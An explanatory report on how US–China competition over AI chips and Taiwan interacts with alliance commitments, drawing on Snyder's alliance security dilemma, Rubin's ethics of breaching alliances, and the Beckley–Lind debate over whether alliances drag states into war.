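# Alliance entrapment and escalation risk in coalition AI competition

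## The AI coalition and its commitments over Taiwan

Alliance entrapment occurs when an ally's risky behaviour draws a state into a conflict. Competition between the United States and China over artificial intelligence (AI) has given this old worry a new setting. Since 2022 Washington has tried to keep the most advanced AI processors out of Chinese hands and has pressed its allies to help. It has gathered friendly governments into a supply-chain grouping, and it develops military AI jointly with a few of them. Most of the processors come from Taiwan, a self-governing island of about 23 million people. The People's Republic of China claims the island and refuses to rule out taking it by force. Several US allies near Taiwan are therefore tied to any fight over it both by a defence treaty with Washington and by an economy that depends on Taiwanese chips.

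### Why the chips matter, and why they come from Taiwan

Training a large AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers until the model predicts its training data well. AI chips do thousands of these calculations at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few, and developers link tens or hundreds of thousands of AI chips in a single data centre. Running a finished model takes the same chips, so a country short of them trains fewer large models and runs fewer copies of the ones it has.

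No country makes these chips alone. American firms, especially Nvidia, design most of them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips designed by other firms, makes nearly all the leading ones. It relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build, on high-bandwidth memory that comes mostly from South Korea, and on chemicals and equipment from Japan. The coalition's membership largely follows this supply chain.

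Estimates of Taiwan's share of chipmaking depend on what they count. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024), by Boston Consulting Group and the US Semiconductor Industry Association, puts Taiwan at 69% of world capacity for logic chips below 10 nanometres in 2022, with South Korea holding the rest. (The nanometre figure labels the generation of the manufacturing process, and smaller figures mean newer processes.) An earlier study by the same two bodies gave 92% for 2019. Taiwan's share of AI chips is higher than the 2022 figure implies, because Nvidia, AMD and Google all depend on TSMC, while much of the Korean output went into phones. The Taipei research firm TrendForce estimates that TSMC took about 70% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in mid-2025. Production is slowly becoming less concentrated in Taiwan. TSMC began making Nvidia's AI chips in Arizona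 in 2025, though at first it still sent them to Taiwan for the final step that joins processor to memory.

Governments care about this because of the AI that the chips make possible. METR, a Californian research group that tests AI systems, measures the longest tasks a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in May 2026, the figure was at least 16 hours, the point beyond which METR regards its own tests as unreliable. These are mostly software tasks, and laboratory scores are a poor guide to performance on a battlefield. Cyber attack is closer to what defence ministries fear, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was the first of its models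 to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability on the company's own risk scale. Experts disagree about how far and how fast AI will advance. The median expert in a spring 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute put artificial general intelligence, on a demanding definition, at 2050, assuming it arrives this century. A government that thinks faster progress even fairly likely has reason to ask which state will hold the computing power when artificial general intelligence arrives.

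### Who owes what to whom

The commitments that bear on a war over Taiwan range from ratified treaties to statements of intent.

| Commitment | Who owes what to whom | How binding |
|---|---|---|
| US–Japan security treaty (1960) | Both act if anyone attacks either of them in territory that Japan administers; Japan gives US forces the use of bases | Treaty; each side chooses its response |
| US–South Korea defence treaty (1953) | Each acts if anyone attacks the other's territory in the Pacific area | Treaty; each side chooses its response |
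| US–Philippines defence treaty (1951) | Each acts if anyone attacks the other's territory, forces, public ships or aircraft in the Pacific | Treaty; each side chooses its response |
| ANZUS treaty, US and Australia (1951) | Much the same as the Philippine treaty | Treaty; each side chooses its response |
| Taiwan Relations Act (1979) | The United States supplies Taiwan with defensive arms and keeps the capacity to resist force against it; Taiwan owes nothing in return | US domestic law; no duty to fight |
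| Chip export controls (since 2022) | Firms need licences to sell AI chips and chipmaking machines to China; Japan and the Netherlands run their own rules | Law for firms; no treaty obliges governments to keep the rules |
| Pax Silica (2025) | 26 signatories intend to cooperate on AI supply chains | Non-binding |
| AUKUS (2021) | Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States share submarine technology and develop military AI together | Treaty for the submarines, political agreement for the AI work; no defence clause |

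In all four treaties, each party declares that it would "act to meet the common danger" in accordance with its own constitutional processes. This obliges each party to act but lets its government decide how, and does not require it to send troops.

A war over Taiwan could trigger all four treaties, although none of them mentions it. If China fired missiles at US bases on Okinawa, it would be attacking territory under Japanese administration, and the core clause of the 1960 treaty would apply. If it sank a US warship east of Taiwan, Manila and Canberra would both have to consider their treaties, which cover forces and public vessels in the Pacific. The Korean treaty covers only territory, so the sinking would not trigger Seoul's obligation, but a strike on the US island of Guam would. The treaty texts set a rough minimum for what allies do, and politics decides the rest. Australia formally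 invoked ANZUS after 11 September 2001, the only time a party has done so, and went on to send forces to Afghanistan, although nobody had such an attack in mind in 1951.

Taiwan has no such treaty. President Carter ended the one it had from the 1950s with effect from 1 January 1980, a year after the United States moved its recognition from Taipei to Beijing. Under the Taiwan Relations Act, which Congress had passed by then, the United States makes available the defensive arms that Taiwan needs to keep a sufficient capacity for self-defence. It also maintains its own capacity to resist force or other coercion against the island. The act describes any attempt to settle Taiwan's future by other than peaceful means, including boycotts and embargoes, as a matter "of grave concern to the United States". If a threat arises, the president must inform Congress promptly, and the two together decide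 on "appropriate action". The act neither requires nor forbids them to fight, and successive presidents have mostly avoided saying whether they would, a practice known as strategic ambiguity.

### Export controls

The chip controls are a different kind of law because they bind companies. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The rules also cover some goods made abroad with American technology, so they can apply to a factory in Taiwan or the Netherlands without its government's agreement. Washington still sought that agreement, and in 2023 Japan and the Netherlands, home to the most important makers of chip machinery outside the United States, introduced controls of their own.

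Washington has loosened its chip export controls as well as tightened them. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip though not its best, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the proceeds. An ally that has accepted commercial losses and angered China to enforce a control must consider that Washington may relax it.

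### Pax Silica

The coalition's most visible institution, Pax Silica, began the same month. It is a State Department initiative and the project of Jacob Helberg, the under secretary for economic affairs. It aims to organise friendly governments around the whole AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and models. Banjo (2026), in *US to announce Norway’s inclusion in Pax Silica group*, described it as a group of countries trying to counter China's influence in those fields. Its founding declaration does not name China, referring instead to "countries or entities of concern".

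The declaration, which NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* prints in full, is short and mildly worded. The signatories "encourage", "believe", "seek" and "intend". In its firmest passages, the governments "understand the importance" of coordinating the enforcement of technology controls and intend to take "complementary actions as appropriate" against the non-market practices of third countries. The declaration has no defence clause, secretariat or penalty for leaving. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* calls it a non-binding declaration of intent that introduces no new semiconductor policies and works mainly as a signal. That reading is hard to dispute from the text alone. The practical measures were export controls, subsidies and mining agreements, which were already in place.

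Reports of the membership conflict, partly because attending a summit and signing the declaration are different things. Seven governments signed at the launch, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation in Washington: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Some early accounts added the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates, but both had only attended, as Azernews reported. The Emirates signed early in 2026 and the Philippines in April. In late October ABC Color's *EE.UU., destaca energía y minerales críticos de Paraguay para “superinteligencia”* (2026) printed a list of signatories alongside the State Department's announcement that Paraguay had become the 26th. With the United States, the list comes to exactly that number:

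- Asia and the Pacific: Australia, India, Japan, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea
- Europe: the European Union as a body, Finland, Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom
- the Middle East: Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates
- the Americas: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama, Paraguay and the United States

All four of the Pacific treaty allies are there. France is not, and neither is Canada, although Canadian officials went to the first summit.

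The grouping now includes the Netherlands, which controls the machines needed to make advanced chips. The Dutch sent a delegation in December 2025 but did not sign. They signed six months later, among nine newcomers that the State Department announced at a Washington summit on 25 June 2026, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). The European Commission signed for the EU the same day. Its notice, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), stresses resilient supply chains, business opportunities and the EU's "tech sovereignty", and does not mention military matters or Taiwan. The EU evidently wants a place in the chip economy, and it would be a stretch to read its signature as a promise about the Taiwan Strait.

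Taiwan takes part in the coalition but has not signed its founding declaration. The State Department left Taiwan off the published list for the first summit, and Helberg then had to deny that Washington had sidelined it, saying that Taiwan "was at the table" (Taipei Times, 2025). In a joint statement with the United States on 27 January 2026, Taiwan endorsed the declaration's principles. US officials have hinted that it might sign, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*, a study of the US–Taiwan chip partnership. Taiwan's Central News Agency describes it as a "non-signatory participant" and reported that a deputy minister attended the June summit (Focus Taiwan, 2026). Taiwan, which makes the chips, also has no defence treaty with the United States.

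Ten of the 26 went further on 15 November 2026 by signing the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces. The ten are the founding seven with India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They mean to protect technology whose theft or illicit transfer to hostile actors would "confer a meaningful military or intelligence advantage", and the infrastructure that supports the AI supply chain, namely ports, communications, energy and the data platforms that coordinate them. They call this protection "a shared endeavor" and say they act "in defense of the prosperity and independence of our peoples". The text uses the term "super intelligence" throughout. The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) explains that the White House requires this term for AI. A footnote to the declaration records that for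 some participants it simply means AI.

The language is closer to an alliance's than anything in the 2025 text, but little has been set up to carry it out. The ten signatories proposed five working groups, on subjects from innovation policy to the security of AI systems. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of the $250 million the State Department announced in March for a Pax Silica fund had been appropriated or spent. The Philippines, the U.S. treaty ally closest to Taiwan after Japan, did not sign, and neither did the Netherlands, Germany or the EU.

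### Military AI

Joint military work on AI involves fewer countries and touches combat more directly. AUKUS, the pact that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced in 2021, is best known for nuclear-powered submarines, but its second part, Pillar II, covers advanced technologies including AI and autonomous systems. In April 2023 the three countries flew a mixed swarm of drones over a British training area. The drones found and tracked military vehicles together, and the teams exchanged AI models between the nations' aircraft and retrained the models in flight. The members have also worked on common software to process sonar data from their submarine-hunting aircraft. In late 2023 Japan and the United States agreed to research AI for the uncrewed aircraft that are to fly beside Japan's next fighter.

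No clause in these projects commits any country to fight. In a war, however, one country's sensors and models could be helping another country's weapons find their targets, and no treaty from the 1950s was written with that in mind.

### Three ways a commitment could widen a war

Supporters argue that these ties make war less likely because Beijing would face many opponents instead of one. Critics fear that the same ties could make a war larger or make it start sooner. This could happen in three ways.

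Commitments over Taiwan can draw an ally into a war it does not want to fight. Japan or the Philippines might find that US forces were already operating from its territory, or that refusing to join would end the alliance.

A commitment can give the adversary a reason to strike early. If Chinese leaders came to believe that losing AI chips would make them weaker each year, they would see waiting as more dangerous than they do now.

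Commitments over Taiwan can also spread a crisis to other countries. Chinese hackers who had gained access to an ally's ports or power grid in peacetime might disrupt them to slow American reinforcements. The ally's government, though far from the Taiwan Strait, would then have to decide whether it was at war.

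## Entrapment, abandonment and the alliance security dilemma

An ally that does not want to fight over Taiwan can loosen its ties to Washington, but Washington then has less reason to defend it. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder called this predicament the alliance security dilemma and built a theory on it.

In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, Snyder (1984) starts with states that have not yet allied. He assumes that they are about equally strong, that none is aggressive but none can know what the others intend, and that wars move too fast for anyone to assemble a coalition once fighting begins. All would be safe enough if none allied, but a state that stays alone risks facing a hostile group, so alliances form anyway. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party makes its own safest choice and all end up worse off than if everyone had held back.

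### The two fears

A state with allies must decide how strongly to back them. It may fear abandonment, in which an ally fails to send troops, changes sides, or withholds support in a diplomatic crisis. It may also fear entrapment, in which it is drawn into a war over an ally's dispute.

Strong backing eases the supporter's fear of abandonment, because a confident ally has no reason to look for other partners. But a confident ally can also take a harder line with its enemies, which raises the risk of entrapment. A state that deters an enemy by promising unconditionally to fight cannot then restrain its ally by threatening to stay out, because nobody believes the threat. Weak backing makes the ally more careful, but it also leads the ally to wonder whether it needs a more reliable partner.

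Whether an ally fears abandonment or entrapment more depends on how much each partner needs the other. Snyder distinguished direct dependence, the need for an ally's help in one's own defence, from indirect dependence, the need to keep the ally out of the enemy's hands. The stronger partner usually has less direct and more indirect dependence. In the Cold War, Western Europe needed American forces to defend it, while the United States needed to keep Western Europe from falling under Soviet control.

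*Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma* (Peh, Park and Paik, 2026) argues that strong states worry mainly about entrapment, while weak states can fear both entrapment and abandonment. Entrapment is the stronger ally's main worry chiefly because it has little fear of abandonment, and it can usually refuse to be drawn into a conflict. A weaker ally has little control over what its protector does and few ways to escape the consequences, so both fears can be high at once. The smaller Pacific allies are roughly in this position, since their protector might fail to defend them or might start a war in their region.

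### Firmness towards the opponent

A state's promise to an ally also affects its opponent, which creates a separate dilemma. Firmness deters an expansionist opponent, but it frightens one that only wants to keep what it has. The frightened opponent arms in reply, leading to what Snyder called an insecurity spiral. Conciliation reassures a defensive opponent but encourages an expansionist one to push harder. The state has to choose without knowing which kind it faces.

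The two dilemmas interact, and a policy that eases one may aggravate the other. If a government stands firm against the opponent, its ally feels safer and abandonment becomes less likely. But the ally may then take more risks and the opponent may feel cornered, both of which make it more likely that the government will be drawn into a war. If the government conciliates the opponent, tension falls and the ally grows more cautious, but the ally may also suspect a deal at its expense and start looking for its own. According to Snyder, a government tries to restrain its ally without alienating it while also deterring the opponent without provoking it.

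Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, faced this problem before 1914. He understood that Britain's tightening ties with France and Russia alarmed Germany, but he feared losing France and Russia if he drew back. In July 1914 he kept both sides guessing. An early promise of support might have emboldened Russia and France, and a promise of neutrality might have emboldened Germany. His clear warning to Berlin came too late to change German decisions. Historians disagree about whether a plain statement either way would have prevented the war. Luigi Albertini thought it would have, but A. J. P. Taylor did not. Snyder thought such straddling could produce a better result than pure firmness or pure conciliation, but also a worse one, especially in conditions like those of 1914. American strategic ambiguity over Taiwan is a standing policy of the same kind.

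### Why two superpowers should have it easier

Snyder thought the dilemma was milder in a bipolar world, where two superpowers are far stronger than every other state. A superpower will defend its main allies whatever the treaty says, because it cannot let its rival have them, and the allies have no comparable protector to turn to. Neither side therefore has much fear of abandonment. The allies can quarrel openly, which is how Snyder explained the persistent disputes inside NATO in the early 1980s, and a superpower can conciliate its rival without worrying that its allies will desert. He noted, however, that bipolar alliances outside Europe had somewhat different dynamics, which he did not explore.

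Wan (2026), in *Thucydides’ Trap or Alliance Trap?*, applies similar reasoning to the United States and China. Both are continental powers, less bound by their allies than Athens and Sparta were. China has only one mutual defence treaty, with North Korea, and President Trump has been loosening America's alliances. Wan concludes that war between the two is becoming less likely, other things being equal. Looser alliances make it less likely that an ally drags Washington into a war, but they also reduce the number of opponents Beijing must expect if it attacks Taiwan. Wan's conclusion depends on which effect is larger, and the logic of bipolarity does not settle that.

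The United States relies on foreign chip suppliers for military AI and could not replace them within a few years. In Snyder's account, a superpower could make up for the loss of an ally by its own efforts. In his terms, the reliance on foreign chips has again made Washington directly dependent on some of its smaller partners. This complicates Wan's suggestion that new military technology further reduces American forces' dependence on allies.

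### Four ways into an ally's war

Much of the disagreement among writers on alliances comes from their loose use of "entrapment". In 2011 the political scientist Tongfi Kim drew a useful distinction between entanglement and entrapment, which Rubin (2026) adopts in *High, Dry and Allied*. Entanglement happens when an alliance compels a state to help its partner in a costly and unprofitable enterprise. Entrapment is the undesirable kind of entanglement, in which the partner "adopts a risky or offensive policy not specified in the alliance agreement". Kim argued that a state cannot enjoy the benefits of an alliance without some risk of entanglement, but can enjoy them without the risk of entrapment.

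**Entrapment.** Italy invaded Greece on 28 October 1940 without properly consulting its ally Germany. The Greeks drove the Italians back into Albania, British forces came to help Greece, and in April 1941 Germany invaded to rescue the Italian campaign. Hitler had not wanted a Balkan campaign that winter, but he had his own reasons to intervene, above all to keep British bombers away from the Romanian oilfields. In most candidate cases of entrapment, the ally drawn in also has its own reasons to act.

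When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the United States went to war although it had no defence treaty with Seoul. In the RAND review *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?*, Priebe, Rooney and colleagues (2021) count Korea among the wars to which entanglement contributed, though never as the only cause. American leaders wanted to protect their reputation for upholding commitments. How often this happens is disputed, but the Korean case matters here because a government felt bound to fight without having signed a promise to do so.

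**Emboldenment** occurs when an ally takes greater risks because it counts on rescue, which economists call moral hazard. It need not lead to war. Kelly (2014), in *My Expanded Lowy Post on Moral Hazard in US Alliances*, argues that Greece and Turkey have used their American protector to compete with each other, much as Japan and South Korea have. The alliance relieved the outside pressures that would otherwise have pushed them to settle. They were trying more to use Washington as a referee than to drag it into a war. In January 1996 Greece and Turkey came close to fighting over two uninhabited islets in the Aegean before American diplomats talked them down. We can't know whether they would have been more careful without a referee.

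In **chain-ganging**, a state follows its ally into war because its own survival depends on the ally's. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, took the idea from Kenneth Waltz (this Snyder is Jack, not Glenn). In their example, from 1914, Germany could not credibly threaten to sit out Austria-Hungary's war because Austria-Hungary's collapse would have left Germany alone in the middle of Europe. A treaty hardly matters in such a case, since the state would have to fight even without one.

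The definition of entrapment affects what counts as evidence of it. Rubin and Priebe and colleagues both include emboldenment in their definitions, so a state is entrapped only if its own support made the ally reckless. Under this definition, the Greek campaign does not count as entrapment, because Mussolini expected an easy victory and was not counting on a German rescue.

Christensen and Snyder also explain why states in the 1930s made the opposite mistake and left others to stop Germany, which is known as buck-passing. Before 1914, governments wrongly believed that attackers had the advantage, so an ally might fall quickly and waiting seemed dangerous. In the 1930s they wrongly believed that defenders had the advantage, so waiting seemed safe. A government that believed AI gave a decisive advantage to whoever struck first would have the same incentives as governments in 1914, whether or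 not the belief was true.

### A worked trade-off

A government might weigh the two fears as in this example, which uses invented numbers. Suppose a loose commitment leaves an ally with a 20% chance of abandonment and a 2% chance of entrapment, while a firm one leaves it with 5% and 8%. If *A* is the harm from abandonment and *E* the harm from entrapment, the expected harm is 0.20*A* + 0.02*E* under the loose commitment and 0.05*A* + 0.08*E* under the firm one. The firm commitment is better when 0.15*A* is greater than 0.06*E*, or when entrapment is less than 2.5 times as harmful as abandonment.

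The answer then depends on where the ally is.

| Ally (illustrative) | Cost of abandonment | Cost of entrapment | Expected cost if loose | Expected cost if firm | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front-line state | 100 | 50 | 21 | 9 | Firm |
| State at the break-even point | 20 | 50 | 5 | 5 | Either |
| Distant state | 10 | 50 | 3 | 4.5 | Loose |

A front-line state could be conquered if its ally abandoned it, which would be worse than even a ruinous war at the ally's side. A distant state would survive the loss of its protector, so war would be much worse for it than abandonment. This may be one reason European governments sign declarations about chips more readily than they talk about the Taiwan Strait.

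The table overstates how certain a front-line state would be of its interests. If the state hosts its protector's bases, entrapment might be as bad for it as abandonment, say a loss of 100 each. A firm commitment is still better, with an expected loss of 13 against 22 for a loose one. But suppose firm support also makes the protector bolder, which raises the chance of entrapment under a firm commitment from 8% to 22%. The expected loss from a firm commitment then rises to 27, and the loose commitment becomes the better choice. Peh and colleagues note that Japan feared entrapment in the late 1950s because it hosted American bases and had no say over their use.

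The model also treats the opponent's behaviour as fixed, which leaves out the main disagreement about alliances. If firmness deters the opponent so well that the chance of entrapment falls to 1%, a firm commitment lowers the risks of both abandonment and entrapment, and the dilemma disappears. If firmness provokes the opponent, the 8% is too low. Those who think the ties with Taiwan's neighbours keep the peace and those who think they invite war are largely disagreeing about how likely a firm commitment is to lead to entrapment.

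### Abandonment by loss of technology

A protector can now abandon an ally by cutting off its technology, without withdrawing any troops. How quickly this affects the ally depends on the technology. If a government stops the sale of AI chips, the ones already installed keep working, and the ally falls behind over years. If the ally uses a model hosted in another country and has no copy of its own, the provider can end access in minutes. Battlefield software falls in between. A system that recognises enemy vehicles or radar signals needs new data and retraining as the enemy changes its equipment, so without updates it might become less accurate within weeks or months.

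Two early examples date from 2025. In January the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that let eighteen countries buy AI chips almost freely and set limits for most others, including Poland and several other NATO members. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply. In March the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week while it pressed Kyiv over peace talks, and the satellite company Maxar cut Ukrainian users off from images held on an American government platform. Neither step breached a defence treaty, because Ukraine had none with the United States and the North Atlantic Treaty does not mention AI chips.

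Governments could also use such access to bargain. Ko (2026), in *Alliance Dilemmas Under the Trump Administration*, finds that Washington has treated its security commitment to South Korea as leverage in disputes over money and trade. A threat to withdraw troops is clumsy, and an ally may doubt that its protector would carry it out. But a protector can delay a licence or a software update by a few weeks, deny that the delay was a threat, and easily reverse the decision. Such threats are therefore easier to believe, and a government may make them more often.

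### Entrapment without a promise to fight

A supply-chain or data commitment can also draw an ally towards a war. The Netherlands has never promised to defend Taiwan, but if war broke out, Washington would expect ASML to stop servicing its machines in China, and Beijing might respond with sanctions or cyber attacks on Dutch targets. China might also regard an ally's sensors or data centres as military targets if they support American forces. This is entanglement, as defined above, because the commitment itself draws the ally in. It becomes entrapment if Washington caused the crisis by acting recklessly, for example by imposing a sudden and sweeping embargo.

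Snyder's theory fits these cases in one important respect, because the ally has to choose between risking abandonment and risking entrapment. An ally that builds its armed forces and economy around American chips, models and data becomes more useful to Washington, which then has more reason to keep it supplied. But this integration also gives China more reason to target it.

The theory fits badly in other respects. Rubin points out that Snyder's dilemma is weaker outside defence pacts, and Pax Silica is not a defence pact. An ally that breaks with it would lose trade and access but keep any existing defence treaty. Technology commitments can also be made separately. A government can enforce chip controls strictly, refuse to share targeting data and say nothing about Taiwan, whereas Snyder's state mainly chose whether to support its ally.

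More seriously, firmness may not protect an ally from abandonment. In Snyder's account, an ally that commits itself more deeply can expect more loyalty in return. President Trump's decision to let China buy the H200 gave the allies that had enforced the chip controls little sign of such loyalty. Suppose, in the illustrative model, that a firm technology commitment cuts the chance of abandonment only from 20% to 15%, while still raising the chance of entrapment from 2% to 8%. Firmness is then better only if the harm from entrapment is less than about 0.83 times the harm from abandonment. Since losing chips is less harmful than a war, few allies would meet that condition on technology grounds alone.

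Allies can also replace American AI software more easily than American military protection. Snyder's European states had no substitute for that protection, but anyone can download models from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. There is no similar substitute for the most advanced chips, so allies are only partly free to switch.

### When an ally may refuse to fight

Political theorists have written little about whether a state may break its promise to defend an ally when it foresees entrapment, and Rubin's article tries to fill that gap. He argues that a state need not always keep the promise. In his example, China credibly threatens South Korea with nuclear attack if it joins an American war, but makes no such threat against the United States. South Korea's help would make little difference to the Americans and might lead to South Korea's destruction. Rubin also argues that a state may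 not break the promise whenever it likes, because allies make solemn promises and rely on them.

He argues that likely entrapment justifies a breach, even when the state's survival is not at stake, if two conditions hold. The state must reasonably believe that there is a high likelihood of imminent entrapment by its ally. It must also have warned the ally clearly, through the proper channels, and failed to change the ally's course.

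Rubin illustrates this with France and Greece, which signed a defence pact in 2021. In his invented case, a new Greek government plans to provoke a Turkish attack on a drillship in disputed waters so that France will have to help it win back northern Cyprus. France learns of the plan and protests at the highest level, without success. Rubin thinks France is permitted to stay out, because Greece is exploiting a promise that France made for another purpose and so forfeits its claim to help until it changes course. He also argues that allies will be less inclined to try entrapment if they know in advance that it cancels the duty to help.

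One objection is that a state can never be sure that its ally is trying to entrap it. Rubin replies that the law of war already deals with such uncertainty. Most lawyers and philosophers accept a pre-emptive attack on an enemy about to strike and condemn a preventive attack against a distant danger, though both rest on fallible beliefs. Rubin would likewise allow a state to breach its alliance commitment only when the evidence was strong and the danger close.

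The reply addresses honest error, but not an opponent who wants the error to happen. Rubin assumes that a known exception for entrapment would make the alliance more cohesive and therefore better at deterring attack, but an enemy would know of the exception too. China already describes American arms sales and official visits to Taiwan as provocations, and it would have a strong reason to persuade Tokyo or Manila that Washington had provoked the war. The more respectable the excuse, the more an attacker would gain by manufacturing it. This does not show that France should fight for the Greece of Rubin's example, but it is a reason against announcing such a rule in advance, as his argument from consequences requires the alliance to do.

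The Pacific treaties may not force governments into such a stark choice, since an ally could send fuel or medical aid instead of warships without violating them. Rubin's argument also would not excuse an ally from a war that China began without provocation. That would be entanglement, which he regards as an inherent burden of having allies.

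## Whether alliances drag states into unwanted wars

The United States has signed defence pacts with more than 60 countries since the Second World War, and any of them might pull it into a war. Beckley (2015), in *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, counted how often this had happened and concluded that it almost never does. Much of the later work builds on this count or disputes it.

### Beckley's count

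Beckley examined all 188 militarized disputes involving the United States from 1948 to 2010. A militarized dispute is an episode in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another, so the category includes both the seizure of a fishing boat and the Vietnam War. He counted a case as entanglement only if an alliance dragged the country into a conflict against its national interest. An alliance might do so by putting leaders' reputations at risk, leading them to see an ally's interests as their own, or provoking adversaries and emboldening allies.

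Beckley found some sign of entanglement in 18 disputes, just under 10% of the total. They belong to five episodes: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo in the 1990s. He thinks even these are doubtful, arguing that in each one Washington had separate reasons to act, limited its support, listened to allies who urged caution, or kept both sides from escalating.

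He describes four ways in which states keep their freedom of action:

- They write loopholes into their agreements. The promise to "act to meet the common danger" in the Pacific treaties is one.
- They sidestep commitments that become too costly.
- They keep a varied set of allies, whose demands offset one another. The Atlantic Council's *Entangling Alliances* (2022) makes a similar case for today's overlapping pacts, calling them a "safety belt" for world order.
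- They make explicit commitments, which deter adversaries and give the stronger partner a hold over allies who might start a war.

Beckley counted at least four cases in which allies kept the United States from escalating, and seven in which the United States broke a commitment or held an ally back. He admits that his sample is biased, because it leaves out wars that an ally fought and the United States avoided. This bias works against his thesis. In 1956, the United States forced Britain and France to abandon their attack on Egypt, whereas entrapment would have drawn it into the war on their side.

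Beckley also found that American officials were often the main advocates of intervention and had to cajole reluctant allies into joining. This suggests that the United States sometimes dragged in its allies, rather than the reverse. South Korea sent some 300,000 soldiers to Vietnam during the war, partly to keep American troops stationed in Korea, while Britain refused to send any. Beckley did not count how often smaller allies fought in American wars against their own judgement, which is the more worrying possibility for Japan or the Philippines.

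### Lind's objections

Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, welcomed Beckley's study but doubted its conclusion. Her review (Lind 2016, *Article Review 52*) appeared after the study was published, but Beckley's own summary answers some of her objections.

Lind's main complaint concerns Beckley's definition of entanglement. Leaders may come to treat preserving their alliances as a vital interest. A war fought to protect those alliances then counts as a war in the national interest, so Beckley's test cannot detect the entanglement. American planners argued that the United States would lose the trust of Japan and NATO if it left Vietnam. Beckley reported these arguments but set them aside as illogical, because the NATO allies wanted Washington to stay out. He called the result "self-entrapment". Lind replied that self-entrapment is one way alliances entangle states.

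Beckley's best argument against ending alliances is that American leaders tend to define their interests too broadly and exaggerate foreign threats, and that without alliances they would keep these habits but lose the partners who advise against intervention. This is persuasive if leaders used credibility as a pretext for wars they already wanted, but less so if worry about credibility changed their decisions. In a March 1965 memorandum, John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon official, attributed 70% of the American aim in Vietnam to avoiding a humiliating defeat, which would damage the country's "reputation as a guarantor", 20% to keeping the territory out of Chinese hands, and 10% to the welfare of the South Vietnamese. The percentages are one official's rhetoric, but they support Lind's view.

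Lind also objected that Beckley scrutinised only the 18 suspicious disputes and left the other 170, including the Korean War, largely unexamined. In 1950 the National Security Council warned that a failure to resist would gravely handicap American efforts to maintain alliances, and Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, linked South Korea to the security of occupied Japan. Beckley also counted the Berlin crises and the Cuban missile crisis as free of entanglement, but Daryl Press, a political scientist she cites, concluded that Kennedy risked war over Cuba mainly because he thought inaction would destroy American credibility over Berlin.

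Beckley would answer that in most disputes American and allied interests already coincided. But officials who led the push to intervene may have done so partly for the sake of their alliances. Lind accepted that nobody could trace the decisions behind all 188 disputes. A close study of a random sample from the 170 would be feasible, and would show whether Korea was an isolated error or a common one.

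The size of the exceptions also matters. Lind quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who remarked that a robust finding "except for Vietnam" has a pretty big exception. Vietnam accounts for more than half of American military deaths in conflicts between 1948 and 2010, and Korea for most of the rest. Entanglement may therefore have contributed to most of these deaths, even though it is rare among disputes. Beckley replies that alliances were only one cause among several, and Drezner partly agreed with him. In his next sentence, which appears in The American Conservative's *Entangling and Enabling Alliances*, Drezner wrote that if the United States is overcommitted abroad, Beckley's findings suggest that alliances are not the reason.

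Lind's last objection is that most of the disputes date from the Cold War. Snyder expected two dominant superpowers to have more freedom from their allies than states in other systems. David Edelstein and Joshua Shifrinson, whom Lind quotes, therefore warned that Beckley's side might be "right on the history but wrong on the implication". Beckley's own list gives them some support, since two of its five episodes fall in the 43 years to 1990 and three in the following 20, but five episodes are too few to establish a trend.

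Beckley's best reply, given in an abstract of his argument in the Belfer Center's *Entangling Alliances*, is that a superpower can flout its commitments with relative impunity and that American commitments are vague to begin with. A change in the balance of power would leave those commitments vague but might end the impunity. *Legacy or Liability*, an audit of American alliances by Chivvis, Zhu and colleagues (2025) for the Carnegie Endowment, suggests that relative American decline could raise the risk because adversaries may act more boldly and cause more crises, and because Washington may take more risks to prove that its commitments are still credible.

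### Korea, Libya and the missing case of entrapment

In a RAND review, Priebe and colleagues counted Korea as a war that entanglement helped to cause. Their conclusion fell between Beckley's and Lind's, though the three lists of episodes only partly overlap.

| Episode | Beckley | Lind | Priebe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean War | No entanglement | Entanglement likely | Contributed |
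| Taiwan Strait crises | Some sign (1954 and 1995–96) | Accepts Beckley's cases | Contributed to two crises |
| Berlin and Cuban missile crises | No entanglement | Entanglement likely | Not listed |
| Vietnam War | Some sign | Clear entanglement | Contributed |
| Bosnia and Kosovo | Some sign | Accepts Beckley's cases | Not listed |
| Libya (2011) | After his data end | Notes the appeal to credibility | Contributed |

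All three include Vietnam and the Taiwan Strait. Priebe and colleagues saw a concern for reputation in Korea, and they also found that Washington had sometimes adopted its partners' interests as its own. They cautioned that nobody yet knew how common or how important entanglement was in American decisions.

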